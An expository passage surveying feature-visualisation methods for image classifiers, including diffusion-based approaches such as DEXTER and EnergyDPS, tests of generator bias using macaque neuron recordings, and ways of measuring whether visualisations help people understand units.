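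$$t^* = \arg\max_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{z} \big[ a(G(z, t)) \big]$$

where $G$ is the whole diffusion process. The method draws fresh noise at every step of the search, since a prompt fitted to one fixed noise would work only with that noise. The learned prompt can then produce any number of pictures, as the learned BigGAN class embedding could. To cut the cost, the team use a faster variant of the diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

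Researchers can put ordinary words around the soft prompt. Adding "a texture of" or "a shape of" before it produces pictures of the textures or shapes that most increase a class output. There is no such simple way to focus on one aspect of a picture using a GAN's latent code.

Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer with DGN-AM on CaffeNet. For the "bee" output, DGN-AM produced bees and DiffExplainer produced flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled. They argue that the older generator hides such biases because it can produce only what its training images contained. That seems too strong, since its ImageNet training photographs included plenty of flowers, and Stable Diffusion is also limited by what it learned. The two searches also had different objectives, with DGN-AM raising the class's raw score and DiffExplainer raising its probability. If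 CaffeNet labels a flower without a bee as "bee", flowers are enough to produce the label, but this does not show that the unit responds more strongly to flowers than to bees.

DiffExplainer can also sort features into spurious and genuine ones without a person looking at the pictures. For each of 90 ImageNet classes, the team visualised the five hidden units that contribute most to the class. A segmentation network then measured how much of each picture the class's object filled, and the team counted units as spurious if their pictures showed little of it. For animal classes whose five units were all spurious or all genuine according to Salient ImageNet, the two methods agreed more than 80% of the time. For classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%, which is low for a choice between two labels. The team attribute this to the quality of the Salient ImageNet labels, which came from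 people looking at heatmaps.

The search can also get stuck, depending on its random starting point, and produce unclear pictures. Although the method uses a text encoder, people can't read the numbers it learns as words. When the team limited it to choosing one real word, it gave "a picture of flower cluster" for "bee".

### DEXTER: forcing the prompt into real words

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, developed this idea into a method that writes a whole phrase. It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks in sentences. The search runs as follows:

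1. A template such as "a picture of a" is followed by one or more blanks for BERT to fill.
2. A soft prompt of 768 numbers goes in front of the template. It shifts BERT's guesses away from the words that would normally fit best.
3. For each blank, BERT gives a score to each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary, and an operation called the Gumbel-softmax picks one.
4. A fixed table converts the chosen entries to CLIP's vocabulary, which is different from BERT's.
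5. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the phrase in four denoising steps, and the classifier processes it.
6. The gradient of the loss travels back through all these networks to the soft prompt, which is the only part that changes.

The loss is $-a$ for a hidden unit with activation $a$, and $-\log p$ for a class with probability $p$. Picking a word normally blocks the gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth approximation that the gradient can pass through. In the conversion table, each BERT entry with no counterpart in CLIP becomes a row of zeros. These entries contribute nothing meaningful to the picture, so the search moves away from them.

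In early experiments, this arrangement barely worked. By the time the gradient had passed through the classifier, the diffusion model, the text encoder and BERT, it was too small to change the soft prompt much. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss with a much shorter path. For each blank, the method remembers the word that has given the lowest activation loss so far, which they call a pseudo-label. The extra loss rewards BERT for predicting that word again:

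$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} - \sum_{i} \log s_i(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the remembered word for blank $i$ and $s_i(y_i)$ is the probability BERT gives it. The gradient of this term passes only through BERT. A single lucky picture could make a poor word look good, so the method averages a word's loss over every time BERT has chosen it, and changes the pseudo-label only if the average beats the current record.

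The team tested the extra loss on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 pictures for each. With several blanks, the classifier recognised the intended class in an average of 11.83 pictures out of 100 without pseudo-labels and 75.43 with them. With a single blank, pseudo-labels raised the average from 23.73 to 43.93. These gains are so large that much of the search may consist of trying words and keeping the ones that work, with the classifier's gradient contributing less.

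A prompt with only the class name scored 64.73, so DEXTER's overall advantage is modest. Almost all of it came from the 15 classes that rely on spurious features, where DEXTER scored 63.00 and the class name scored 43.06. For the 15 classes that rely on the object itself, the two were nearly equal, at 87.86 and 86.40. This makes sense, because the class name already describes the object but leaves out the background the classifier relies on. But the results varied widely between classes.

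In the Waterbirds dataset, most landbirds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of these words names a bird, so a reader can guess without seeing a picture that the classifier relies on the background. DEXTER can also use a chatbot to caption 50 pictures and write a report on the classifier's likely biases.

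Carnemolla and colleagues call the method data-free because it does not use the classifier's training photographs. However, it depends on BERT, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on very large collections of text and images.

### Doing without a prompt

Some features may have no good description in words. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a search over prompts will miss them, because it can reach only the kinds of picture that some prompt produces. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. It aims to draw pictures from the distribution

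$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the diffusion model is to produce picture $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts. This resembles the product that Plug and Play Generative Networks used. Of all distributions with the same average activation, it is the closest to the diffusion model's own, by a standard measure called KL divergence. At each denoising step, EnergyDPS guesses the finished image, measures the feature's activation on that guess, and moves the noisy image in the direction that raises it.

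The team tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision model, using features from a type of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to re-express activations as many directions, only a few of which are active at once, so that each ideally stands for one feature. On 100 random features, the team tuned EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and MACO to reach similar activations. EnergyDPS's images scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO's and 0.33 for DiffExplainer's. Raters in a small blinded study also found EnergyDPS's images clearer.

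The evidence that language caused DiffExplainer's poor results is weaker. The team describes two of the published examples as heart-shaped and wing-like features, so words for them exist. DiffExplainer's unstable search could explain its failure on these just as well. A soft prompt is also not restricted to real words, so it can produce a wider range of pictures than a written prompt can.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested the influence of text more directly by adding a second objective to EnergyDPS that rewarded pictures for matching a fixed phrase. As the match with the phrase rose from 4 to 41, the pictures changed a great deal, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Very different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, and a method that works through text may choose among them for reasons unrelated to the feature.

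Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also avoid written prompts in *Structured Visual Landscape*, and their method, Vis-Lens, doesn't need a search for each picture. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts CLIP's numerical summary of an image. For each unit, a small network learns from photographs and their activations to rearrange these summaries, so that photographs that activate the unit strongly gather around one point and those that activate it weakly gather around another. Moving a photograph's summary towards the first point should produce a picture that activates the unit more, and moving it towards the second should produce one that activates it less.

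Most of the tests were on regions of the human brain and used a model's predictions instead of new recordings. Vis-Lens lowered the predicted response in all seven regions in the main comparison, while an earlier method, which reversed the direction that raised a response, lowered it in only three. There is much less published evidence for artificial networks, with examples from one unit in each of two networks. In one of these networks, both the photographs that most strongly activated the unit and the generated pictures showed green plants and insects.

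### Features inside a diffusion model

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026), the diffusion model is the network under study, whereas in DiG-IN it is used to turn the result into a realistic picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualise features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, uses gradient ascent on the compressed image, and the decoder turns the result into pixels only at the end.

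A denoiser runs many times for each image, and a feature may play different roles early and late in the process. The method therefore runs the model on its training data to find up to three time-steps at which the feature is most often among the strongest, and makes a separate visualisation for each. The denoiser is trained to handle a certain amount of noise at each time-step, so the method can also mix fresh noise into the image before every run. This improved the visualisations of some features and made others worse, so the team kept whichever version looked better.

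When the search started from random noise, it produced only more noise. The researchers therefore start it from a picture that Stable Diffusion generates while they artificially strengthen the feature, a technique called steering. They also use random shifts and rotations, and a filter that reduces fine detail in the gradient, as earlier methods did. They add a penalty that keeps the numbers in the compressed image roughly between −3 and 3, because the decoder produces oversaturated colours outside that range. Another penalty keeps the numbers' average and spread close to normal.

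The team compared individual channels of the layer with features from a sparse autoencoder. The picture for one channel mixed eyes, paws, fur and feathers. The channel's activation reached 14.3, compared with 3–5 in normal use, so the search had activated it strongly, but the picture was still unclear. The autoencoder's features often gave clearer pictures, including human figures, roses and cables.

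For feature 9984, the search produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every time-step and from every random start. The natural exemplars showed quite different objects, and their shared diagonal layout was hard to notice before seeing the visualisation. The steered starting pictures had no consistent diagonals, so the pattern must have come from the search. The obvious next test would be to give the model new images with and without diagonal layouts. The team judged all the results by eye and studied only one layer of one model.

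### What each design gains and loses

| Method | What the search adjusts | Readable words? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiG-IN | Starting noise and conditioning | No | Gradients through at least 20 denoising steps |
| DiffExplainer | Soft prompt for CLIP | Only in a one-word version | Gradients through fewer than 10 denoising steps |
| DEXTER | Soft prompt for BERT | Yes | About 10 minutes per class |
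| EnergyDPS | The noisy image at each denoising step | No | Many denoising steps and a lot of memory |
| Vis-Lens | Nothing for each picture | No | Training a small network for each unit |
| Latent visualisation by optimisation | The compressed image | No | About a minute per feature, after a large survey of activations |

The compute figures come from different hardware and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of which methods are practical for thousands of units.

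Diffusion models seem to have made the pictures more realistic. Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to score pictures from 0 to 1 on whether they were closer to "Good photo." or "Bad photo." DEXTER scored 0.94, DiffExplainer 0.89, DGN-AM 0.74 and the hand-written priors of Yosinski's team 0.37. But a picture can score well on this measure without showing what the unit responds to.

Words are easier to search, count and compare than pictures, but they can lose detail. For example, a method limited to a single word might label all four water neurons in DiG-IN "water", which would be correct but would hide the differences between them. DEXTER's longer phrases could capture some of those differences, provided that BERT and CLIP have words for them. DiG-IN's pictures can show the differences directly, but someone then has to work out what they are. Stable Diffusion also has to be able to draw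 the feature, and Augustin and colleagues warn that their search may miss a concept the model never learned.

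## Does the picture show what the neuron prefers or what the generator prefers?

A search through a generator can return only pictures the generator can draw. Anything in the resulting picture may be there because it activates the unit, or because the generator tends to draw it anyway. A two-pixel example shows how misleading this can be.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightnesses $a$ and $b$, and a neuron's activation is

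$$f(a, b) = 3a + b$$

Brightening the whole image raises the activation, so to compare images fairly we give them the same length, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Among images of length 1, the neuron responds most to the one whose pixels are in the ratio 3:1, with an activation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16.

Now suppose a generator can draw only images whose pixels are in the ratio 1:2. At length 1 it can draw just one, with $a = 1/\sqrt{5}$ and $b = 2/\sqrt{5}$. The activation is

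$$\frac{3 + 2}{\sqrt{5}} = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$$

which is about 71% of the maximum. The second pixel is twice as bright as the first, so a viewer would conclude that the neuron responds mainly to the second pixel. In fact, it is three times as sensitive to the first.

A fairly high activation does not reveal the problem. A different neuron that computes $a + 3b$ would get the same picture, which would activate it to 99% of its own maximum.

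Real generators can produce an enormous variety of pictures, so their influence is weaker but harder to see. Comparing an image's activation with the highest possible activation doesn't help much in practice, because the images with the highest activations may be fooling images. A better test is to change the network and keep the generator the same. The two-pixel generator would fail this test because it produces the same picture whatever the neuron computes.

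### Same generator, different networks

Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on DGN-AM, which searches the codes of a generator trained to invert CaffeNet. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's design, each on 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. To make the altered ones, they cut photographs into quarters and rejoined them in random order for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third.

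They then visualised the class outputs of all three networks with the original generator. The pictures for ordinary classes mostly showed whole, sharp objects in realistic colours, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator therefore does not force every picture to look like an ordinary photograph.

The conditions of this test were favourable, however. Each network had to tell ordinary photographs from altered ones, so its training rewarded sensitivity to arrangement, colour or sharpness. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to tell a cut-up photograph of a robin from an intact one. If one of its units is indifferent to how a bird's parts are arranged, the generator may still draw a whole bird, because the codes it learned from describe whole scenes. The experiment could not detect this. Nguyen and colleagues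 took the result as evidence that CaffeNet's class outputs respond to the overall structure of objects and not only to local texture. That is plausible, but the test provides clearer evidence of it for the specially trained networks than for CaffeNet.

Some of DGN-AM's pictures show only part of an object. Pictures for dog classes often show patches of fur, and a school bus may appear at the edge of the frame. To find out whether the method was at fault, the team took the photographs from five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) and moved those that showed the object in a canonical view, such as a dog standing on four legs, into five new classes. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The pictures for the new classes showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, a terrier on its feet and a standing cat. The pictures for the original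 five classes, which kept the remaining photographs, resembled the earlier, incomplete ones.

This suggests that the incomplete pictures reflected what the units had learned. Only 2% of the original school-bus photographs showed a canonical view, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, whose generated pictures had shown whole objects from the start. The pattern isn't perfect, since cups and joysticks had similar figures (18% and 19%) but only joysticks gave canonical pictures. The new bus class also started with only about 26 photographs, which is 2% of the roughly 1,300 in each class. The team filled it up with modified copies, so the unit may have learned an unusually specific view of a bus.

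The pictures also change as a classifier learns. Nguyen and colleagues visualised a copy of CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps, and the pictures became clearer over the first 200,000 steps as the classifier became more accurate. For "swimming trunks", the pictures gradually changed from people against a blue ocean to the clothing itself. The generator stayed the same, so these changes must have come from the classifier.

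But the same experiments also hint at how much the generator contributes. The team trained a network on 10% of ImageNet until it classified all of its training photographs correctly. It was right about 20.2% of new photographs, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained network. The pictures generated for its units were worse than those for the fully trained network, but still recognisable. A recognisable picture is therefore weak evidence that a unit can reliably detect the object in it.

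For some units, researchers can work out the best image without a search. In CaffeNet's first layer, a unit's weights specify which small pattern activates it most. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues searched the same generator with a genetic algorithm and obtained images that resembled these patterns. They also built artificial units with a single preferred image, and the search recovered it. These tests show that the generator can produce the right image for simple or specially built units. For most units deeper in a network, the best image isn't known, so researchers can't check the result this way.

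### Where the generator gets in the way

As described earlier, the generator's pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet than for CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues also visualised a heavily modified version of CaffeNet that classifies human actions in video frames. The pictures were less sharp than those for the scene network. The cause could be the network's design or the subject matter, since ImageNet photographs mostly centre on objects and the video frames show people doing things.

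This makes faults in a picture harder to interpret. If the picture for a unit in a CaffeNet-style network is blurry, the unit may well have learned from blurry images, as in the blurring experiment. With a ResNet, the same blur may come from the mismatch between the network and the generator. Training a new generator for each network could reduce the mismatch, but the team thought this would take too many resources.

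Another problem is that DGN-AM generates faces poorly, so its image for a unit that responds to faces may show a distorted face that a viewer does not recognise. The viewer could easily conclude that the unit responds to a pink, rounded texture.

An apparent limitation of the generator sometimes reflects what the neurons respond to. DGN-AM's pictures for the "Indian elephant" and "African elephant" units look nearly identical, but the four training photographs that most activate one unit are also nearly impossible to tell apart from the four that most activate the other. The similarity is therefore not good evidence that the generator can draw only one kind of elephant. Checking the training photographs takes little effort and can settle cases like this.

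### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

The experiments so far relied on people looking at the pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a numerical check in *Don't trust your eyes*. They reasoned that if a visualisation for "cat" explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as those photographs do. They applied the check to GoogLeNet's class outputs, using images made with Olah's method. That method doesn't use a GAN, so the results do not directly apply to DGN-AM or to diffusion methods.

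At each layer, the team measured the correlation between the activations produced by two images. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs consisting of a photograph and the visualisation for its class ($r_{\text{vis}}$). They then put the last figure on a scale set by the other two:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

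A score of 1 means the cat visualisation resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more closely than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low scores are not a great concern in the earliest layers, because a useful visualisation could have unusual colours and textures. They matter more in the middle layers, because many units there are supposed to respond to object parts such as paws. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

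That conclusion may be a little too strong, because both ends of the scale come from comparing photographs with each other. A visualisation's unnatural style could lower its score even if the image contains the right paws and ears.

Pictures from a generator would probably score higher, since they look more like photographs. But a high score would not show that the picture's content came from the classifier. A generator could draw a realistic cat without any input from the classifier, and that picture would probably score well. Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient.

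They also proved that knowing a unit's most and least activating images guarantees very little about its response to other images. For example, if each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, with no limit on the image's length, the two-pixel neuron that computes $3a + b$ has its highest activation, 4, when both pixels are 1, and its lowest, 0, when both are 0. The same is true of the neuron that computes $a + 3b$. But when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the first neuron's activation is 3 and the second's is 1. Someone who knew only the two extreme images and their activations could not tell whether the response to this image would be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

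The proofs show that, for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the halfway value. A guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single number. The same difficulty applies with a generator, because the search still returns an extreme case from a smaller set of images.

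These are worst-case results. Real units are not arbitrary functions, and viewers know a good deal about what photographs contain. Visualisations may still help people in practice, but the proofs show why researchers need experiments to find out.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always looking at real images as well.

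### The case for weaker priors

If a strong prior makes it hard to tell where a picture's content came from, one option is to use a weaker prior, as Tagade and Rumbelow do in their method, Prototype Generation. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the method optimises the pixels directly, with no generator and only minimal penalties on fine detail. It applies random transformations, such as shifts and rotations, to prevent adversarial noise, and includes an extra objective that rewards variety among the images.

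The advantage of this procedure is that only the classifier has learned what a candle looks like, so a recognisable flame in the picture almost certainly comes from the classifier. A flame in a picture from a generator is weaker evidence about the classifier, because the generator was also trained on many images of candles.

People often find pictures made with a weak prior harder to read. When one is unreadable, the unit may respond to something unfamiliar, or the search may have drifted towards a fooling image. Even minimal penalties and transformations are a prior, and they favour patterns that survive shifting and rotation. A class output may also respond to many features, and showing a particular one reliably would probably take more images per search and careful tuning of the variety objective. Tagade and Rumbelow entered the method in a competition to find planted flaws, and the competition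 report describes this difficulty as a limit on using it for that purpose.

The choice also depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the two-pixel example, a direct search correctly finds the ratio 3:1. But if every camera produced images in the ratio 1:2, the neuron's response to 3:1 would never matter in practice. Someone who wants to predict how a classifier will treat photographs mostly needs to know which realistic images activate a neuron. Restricting the search to a generator's images makes sense for that purpose, as long as they are as varied as the photographs. Someone looking for every input that could activate the neuron has more reason to use a weak prior.

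Using two different priors on the same unit gives some of the benefits of both. A feature that appears in both pictures is unlikely to be an artefact of either prior. Neuroscientists have used two generators in this way to study neurons in monkeys' brains.

### Testing the generators on brain cells

The 2016 generator might suit networks like CaffeNet unusually well, so recordings from the brain are a useful independent test of it. A monkey's visual cortex shares none of CaffeNet's weights, and a neuron's firing rate measures success regardless of how good the picture looks to people.

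Ponce and colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual pathway, in six macaques. Each search started from 40 grey textures and ran for up to 250 rounds. Firing in response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of those the response to synthetic images was stronger. The generator can therefore produce images that these neurons respond to very strongly, even though the images are far from realistic.

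The team also tested the method in the primary visual cortex (V1), where many neurons respond to lines at a certain angle. Researchers can measure that angle separately with striped patterns. The angles in the synthetic images matched these measurements fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 when the team shuffled the data. The test covered only six experiments in one animal, but it is one of the few cases where an independent measurement could have shown the picture to be wrong.

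The team also tested whether the synthetic images could predict responses to new photographs. For recording sites in three monkeys, they chose photographs whose fc6 activations were close to, moderately different from, or very different from those of the site's synthetic image. Among the photographs, responses were strongest to the closest group and weakest to the most distant. The synthetic images produced stronger responses than any group of photographs.

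Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, ran about 250 searches with the same generator in two monkeys. In the inferotemporal cortex, 71% of searches in one animal and 83% in the other ended with stronger responses than they began with. In 61% and 55% of searches, the final images also drew stronger responses than reference pictures the team had picked to suit the site. Searches in early visual areas often gave black-and-white contours, while those in the inferotemporal cortex gave shapes resembling faces, bodies and fruit. Because the generator was the same throughout, the differences between areas must reflect the neurons.

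Rose and colleagues suggest that this flexibility arises because the search can try codes unlike those of any photograph, which may produce pictures that resemble no object. But BigGAN's pictures nearly always contain an object. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used both generators to reconstruct random photographs. The 2016 generator reproduced them much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to produce something object-like whatever the photograph showed. A BigGAN search might therefore do worse on a test like the one with cut-up photographs.

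Wang and Ponce ran paired searches with the two generators at the same recording sites in two monkeys. They interleaved the two generators' pictures so that changes in the animal's attention would affect both searches equally. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level.

| Visual area | Successful searches, 2016 generator | Successful searches, BigGAN |
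|---|---|---|
| V1 (earliest) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (latest) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's failure in V1 resembles the two-pixel example. V1 neurons respond to simple patterns such as edges, and a generator that draws whole animals and vehicles has few ways to produce patterns that make them respond more strongly. The final picture would still look like a realistic object, so someone who saw it without the firing rates might think the neuron responds to that object.

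In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators did about equally well, but with very different pictures. For one site, the 2016 generator produced a brown, curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature standing on grass. The two pictures drew similar firing rates, and the curve of the bird's neck matched the curved surface. The curve seems to come from the neuron's preference, and the rest of the bird from BigGAN. A researcher who used only BigGAN could reasonably have called this a bird neuron.

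The evidence that this happens generally is weaker than the example suggests. Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the pictures were most closely linked to firing by using AlexNet's activations at each position to predict the neuron's responses. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and close to 0 when they came from different sites. The final pictures were also more similar for the same site, but only slightly, with an average similarity score of 0.414 against 0.397. Both differences were statistically significant and support the idea that the pictures share local features, but a viewer couldn't count on finding a clear match in any given pair.

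In the same study, Wang and Ponce tested artificial networks. Units in every layer tested reached higher activations with the 2016 generator than with the more realistic BigGAN, even in the final layer, which classifies objects. The gap was smaller in the deepest layers. Wang and Ponce attribute the 2016 generator's advantage to these networks' known tendency to rely on texture. Another possible reason is that this generator's codes came from a network of the same type. The two generators differ in many ways, including design and training, and the study did not separate the effects of these differences.

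Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators, so that researchers do not mistake one generator's biases for a property of the neuron. They also suggest trying diffusion models. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, used a diffusion model to make pictures for regions of the human brain. They use a model that predicts a person's brain responses to search for a numerical summary of an image, and the diffusion model then turns that summary into a picture. This last step could lose or add something, so they check the finished pictures with a separate prediction model that was not used in the search. They also showed new participants pictures designed to affect the amygdala, a region not mainly concerned with vision, and the brain scans were consistent with the predictions.

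### Strong responses to images without a name

Some of the images that neurons respond to most strongly are hard to name. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, studied macaque neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. They used the 2016 generator and a genetic algorithm to make images for these neurons. The neurons responded to the generated images as strongly as to photographs of faces. The researchers also made images for neurons that do not respond more to faces, and showed both kinds of image to people online.

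A low rate of recognition could just mean that the generator is bad at drawing faces, a concern given DGN-AM's results. The team therefore adjusted the generator's codes until its output resembled particular photographs of faces as closely as possible. These redrawn faces have the generator's style, but no neuron influenced them. In separate experiments, participants said whether each image contained a face and rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

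| Images that participants saw | Said there was a face | Average face-likeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Generator images made for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Generator images made for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator's style lowered the ratings but cannot explain most of the gap, because the generator can draw a recognisable face and the searches for face neurons usually produced something else. When participants described these images in one word, their most common answer was "monkey", at 14%, and only 4% of answers were "face". When they had to choose among five categories, including "face", they chose "face" 44% of the time, compared with 27% for images made for other neurons and 20% expected by guessing. The images therefore look somewhat like faces,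 but not enough for most people to call them faces.

Bardon and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces rather than to faces as a category. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* supports a similar view. If this is right, an image can be a good guide to what a neuron responds to even when nobody can name what the image shows.

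Alternatively, the synthetic images may be extreme cases, roughly like fooling images for classifiers, that reveal little about how face neurons normally behave. Among natural images, including photographs of objects other than faces, face neurons did tend to respond more to those that people rated as more face-like. The label "face neuron" might therefore be useful for predicting responses to photographs but not to synthetic images. The study also compared monkeys' neurons with human judgements, and monkeys may see these images differently.

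The answer may also depend on when the response is measured. Wang and Ponce found that neurons in the posterior inferotemporal cortex responded more strongly to the 2016 generator's images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and more strongly to BigGAN's objects from about 110 milliseconds. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes a related finding, that face-selective neurons first respond to both faces and objects and then switch to specific facial features. The searches averaged over the whole response, which can hide such a change. Most artificial vision networks have no equivalent, because each unit gives a single fixed activation for each image.

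## How can one measure whether a picture helps a person understand a neuron?

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues saw no rigorous way to measure human interpretability, and there is still no direct measure of it. But researchers can give people a task that requires some knowledge of a unit and check whether a picture makes them better at it. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the benefit as the difference between two probabilities:

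$$\text{informativeness} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The survey calls this quantity explanation utility and applies it to predictions about inputs the person has not seen. The result depends heavily on what the person has to predict and on what the comparison group sees.

### Tasks with a right answer

The most widely used task comes from Borowski and colleagues. A participant sees up to nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and, in some versions, up to nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between them. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the strong one. Guessing in this forced-choice task gives the right answer 50% of the time. With the same click, the participant also rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

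The team took the query images from the two ends of the unit's response range because they wanted an upper bound on how much the references could help. A participant who succeeds can therefore tell extreme cases apart, but might be unable to rank two ordinary photographs. A participant can also succeed with the wrong idea of what causes the response. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually pick the right photograph, because most photographs of dogs show their eyes.

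Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that can separate these two ideas. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square painted over in a plain colour. One copy has the square where it reduces the activation most, and the other has it where the reduction is smallest. The participant sees nine reference images and tries to pick the copy that activates the unit more. Knowing that the unit responds to eyes should help when one square covers a dog's eyes and the other covers its back.

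However, a square of that size hides some fur along with the eyes, so the task cannot test finer distinctions. It also tests only what happens when something disappears, not when it changes colour or shape. When Fel and colleagues adapted the task to test their MACO images on 191 people, they noticed that the square often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious.

Nobody knows exactly what most units respond to, so some researchers create a case where the answer is known. They plant a trojan, a flaw that makes the network misbehave whenever an image contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch or a texture. Participants look at visualisations of the network and pick the trigger from a fixed list. A correct choice means that the picture contained enough of the trigger to rule out the other options, but the person might not have thought of the trigger without the list,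 and the same method might not reveal a flaw that the network had learned on its own. The survey also defines a more demanding measure, debugging utility, which is how much more often people fix a model's errors when they have the explanation.

One can also show people a new photograph and ask them to click where the feature appears. Participants can't find the answer by eliminating alternatives, and they don't need the vocabulary to describe the feature. But a correct click on a bird's head doesn't show whether the person thinks the feature is the beak, the colour red or a round shape.

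### Descriptions and ratings

Asking people to describe a feature in their own words reveals more of what they think, but someone then has to decide whether the description is right. Many studies of written descriptions ask raters whether the text fits the images that activate the unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this does not check whether other images that fit the text also activate the unit. For a unit that responds to dogs, the description "animal" fits all the top photographs, even though most animals do not activate it.

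Their alternative is to check a description against the whole dataset. If $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the image contains the described thing and 0 otherwise, the score is the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations. "Animal" now scores poorly because of all the cats and horses that leave the unit inactive.

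Labelling every image for one description would cost about $600, and raters make mistakes. Oikarinen's team measured an error rate of 13% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. If 10 images in 10,000 contain a lizard, raters with that error rate would find about 9 of them but also report lizards in about 1,300 images that have none. The team therefore showed raters mostly images that activated the unit and that an automatic model predicted would contain the described thing, then corrected for the biased selection. They also combined several people's answers, allowing for the error rate. These steps cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

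The simplest method is to ask people how clear a picture is. Zhou and colleagues did this to compare EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, using four people and two AI models as raters. The raters saw four images at a time without being told which method made them. They wrote down what the images had in common and scored their clarity from 1 to 4. The team also measured how similar the descriptions were to one another.

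A high rating means the four images share an obvious theme. The raters saw no activations or photographs, so they could not tell whether the feature responds to that theme. This is a particular problem for images made with a generator, because these can look clear whatever the feature is.

### Why a study needs two baselines

Random guessing in a two-choice task is right 50% of the time, but in the occlusion task, people who had seen no reference images were right 60% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for strategies that could explain this. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object would give about 63%, and so would always choosing the copy in which the square covers the more uniform area. Both strategies make sense because hiding a uniform area, such as a patch of blue sky, rarely changes a unit's response much.

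If people who see a new kind of visualisation score 66% on this task, they are 16 points above 50% but only 6 points above what people achieve without pictures. Low scores could also mean that participants were careless. To check this, the two lead authors took the test and did only 1–6% better than the paid participants.

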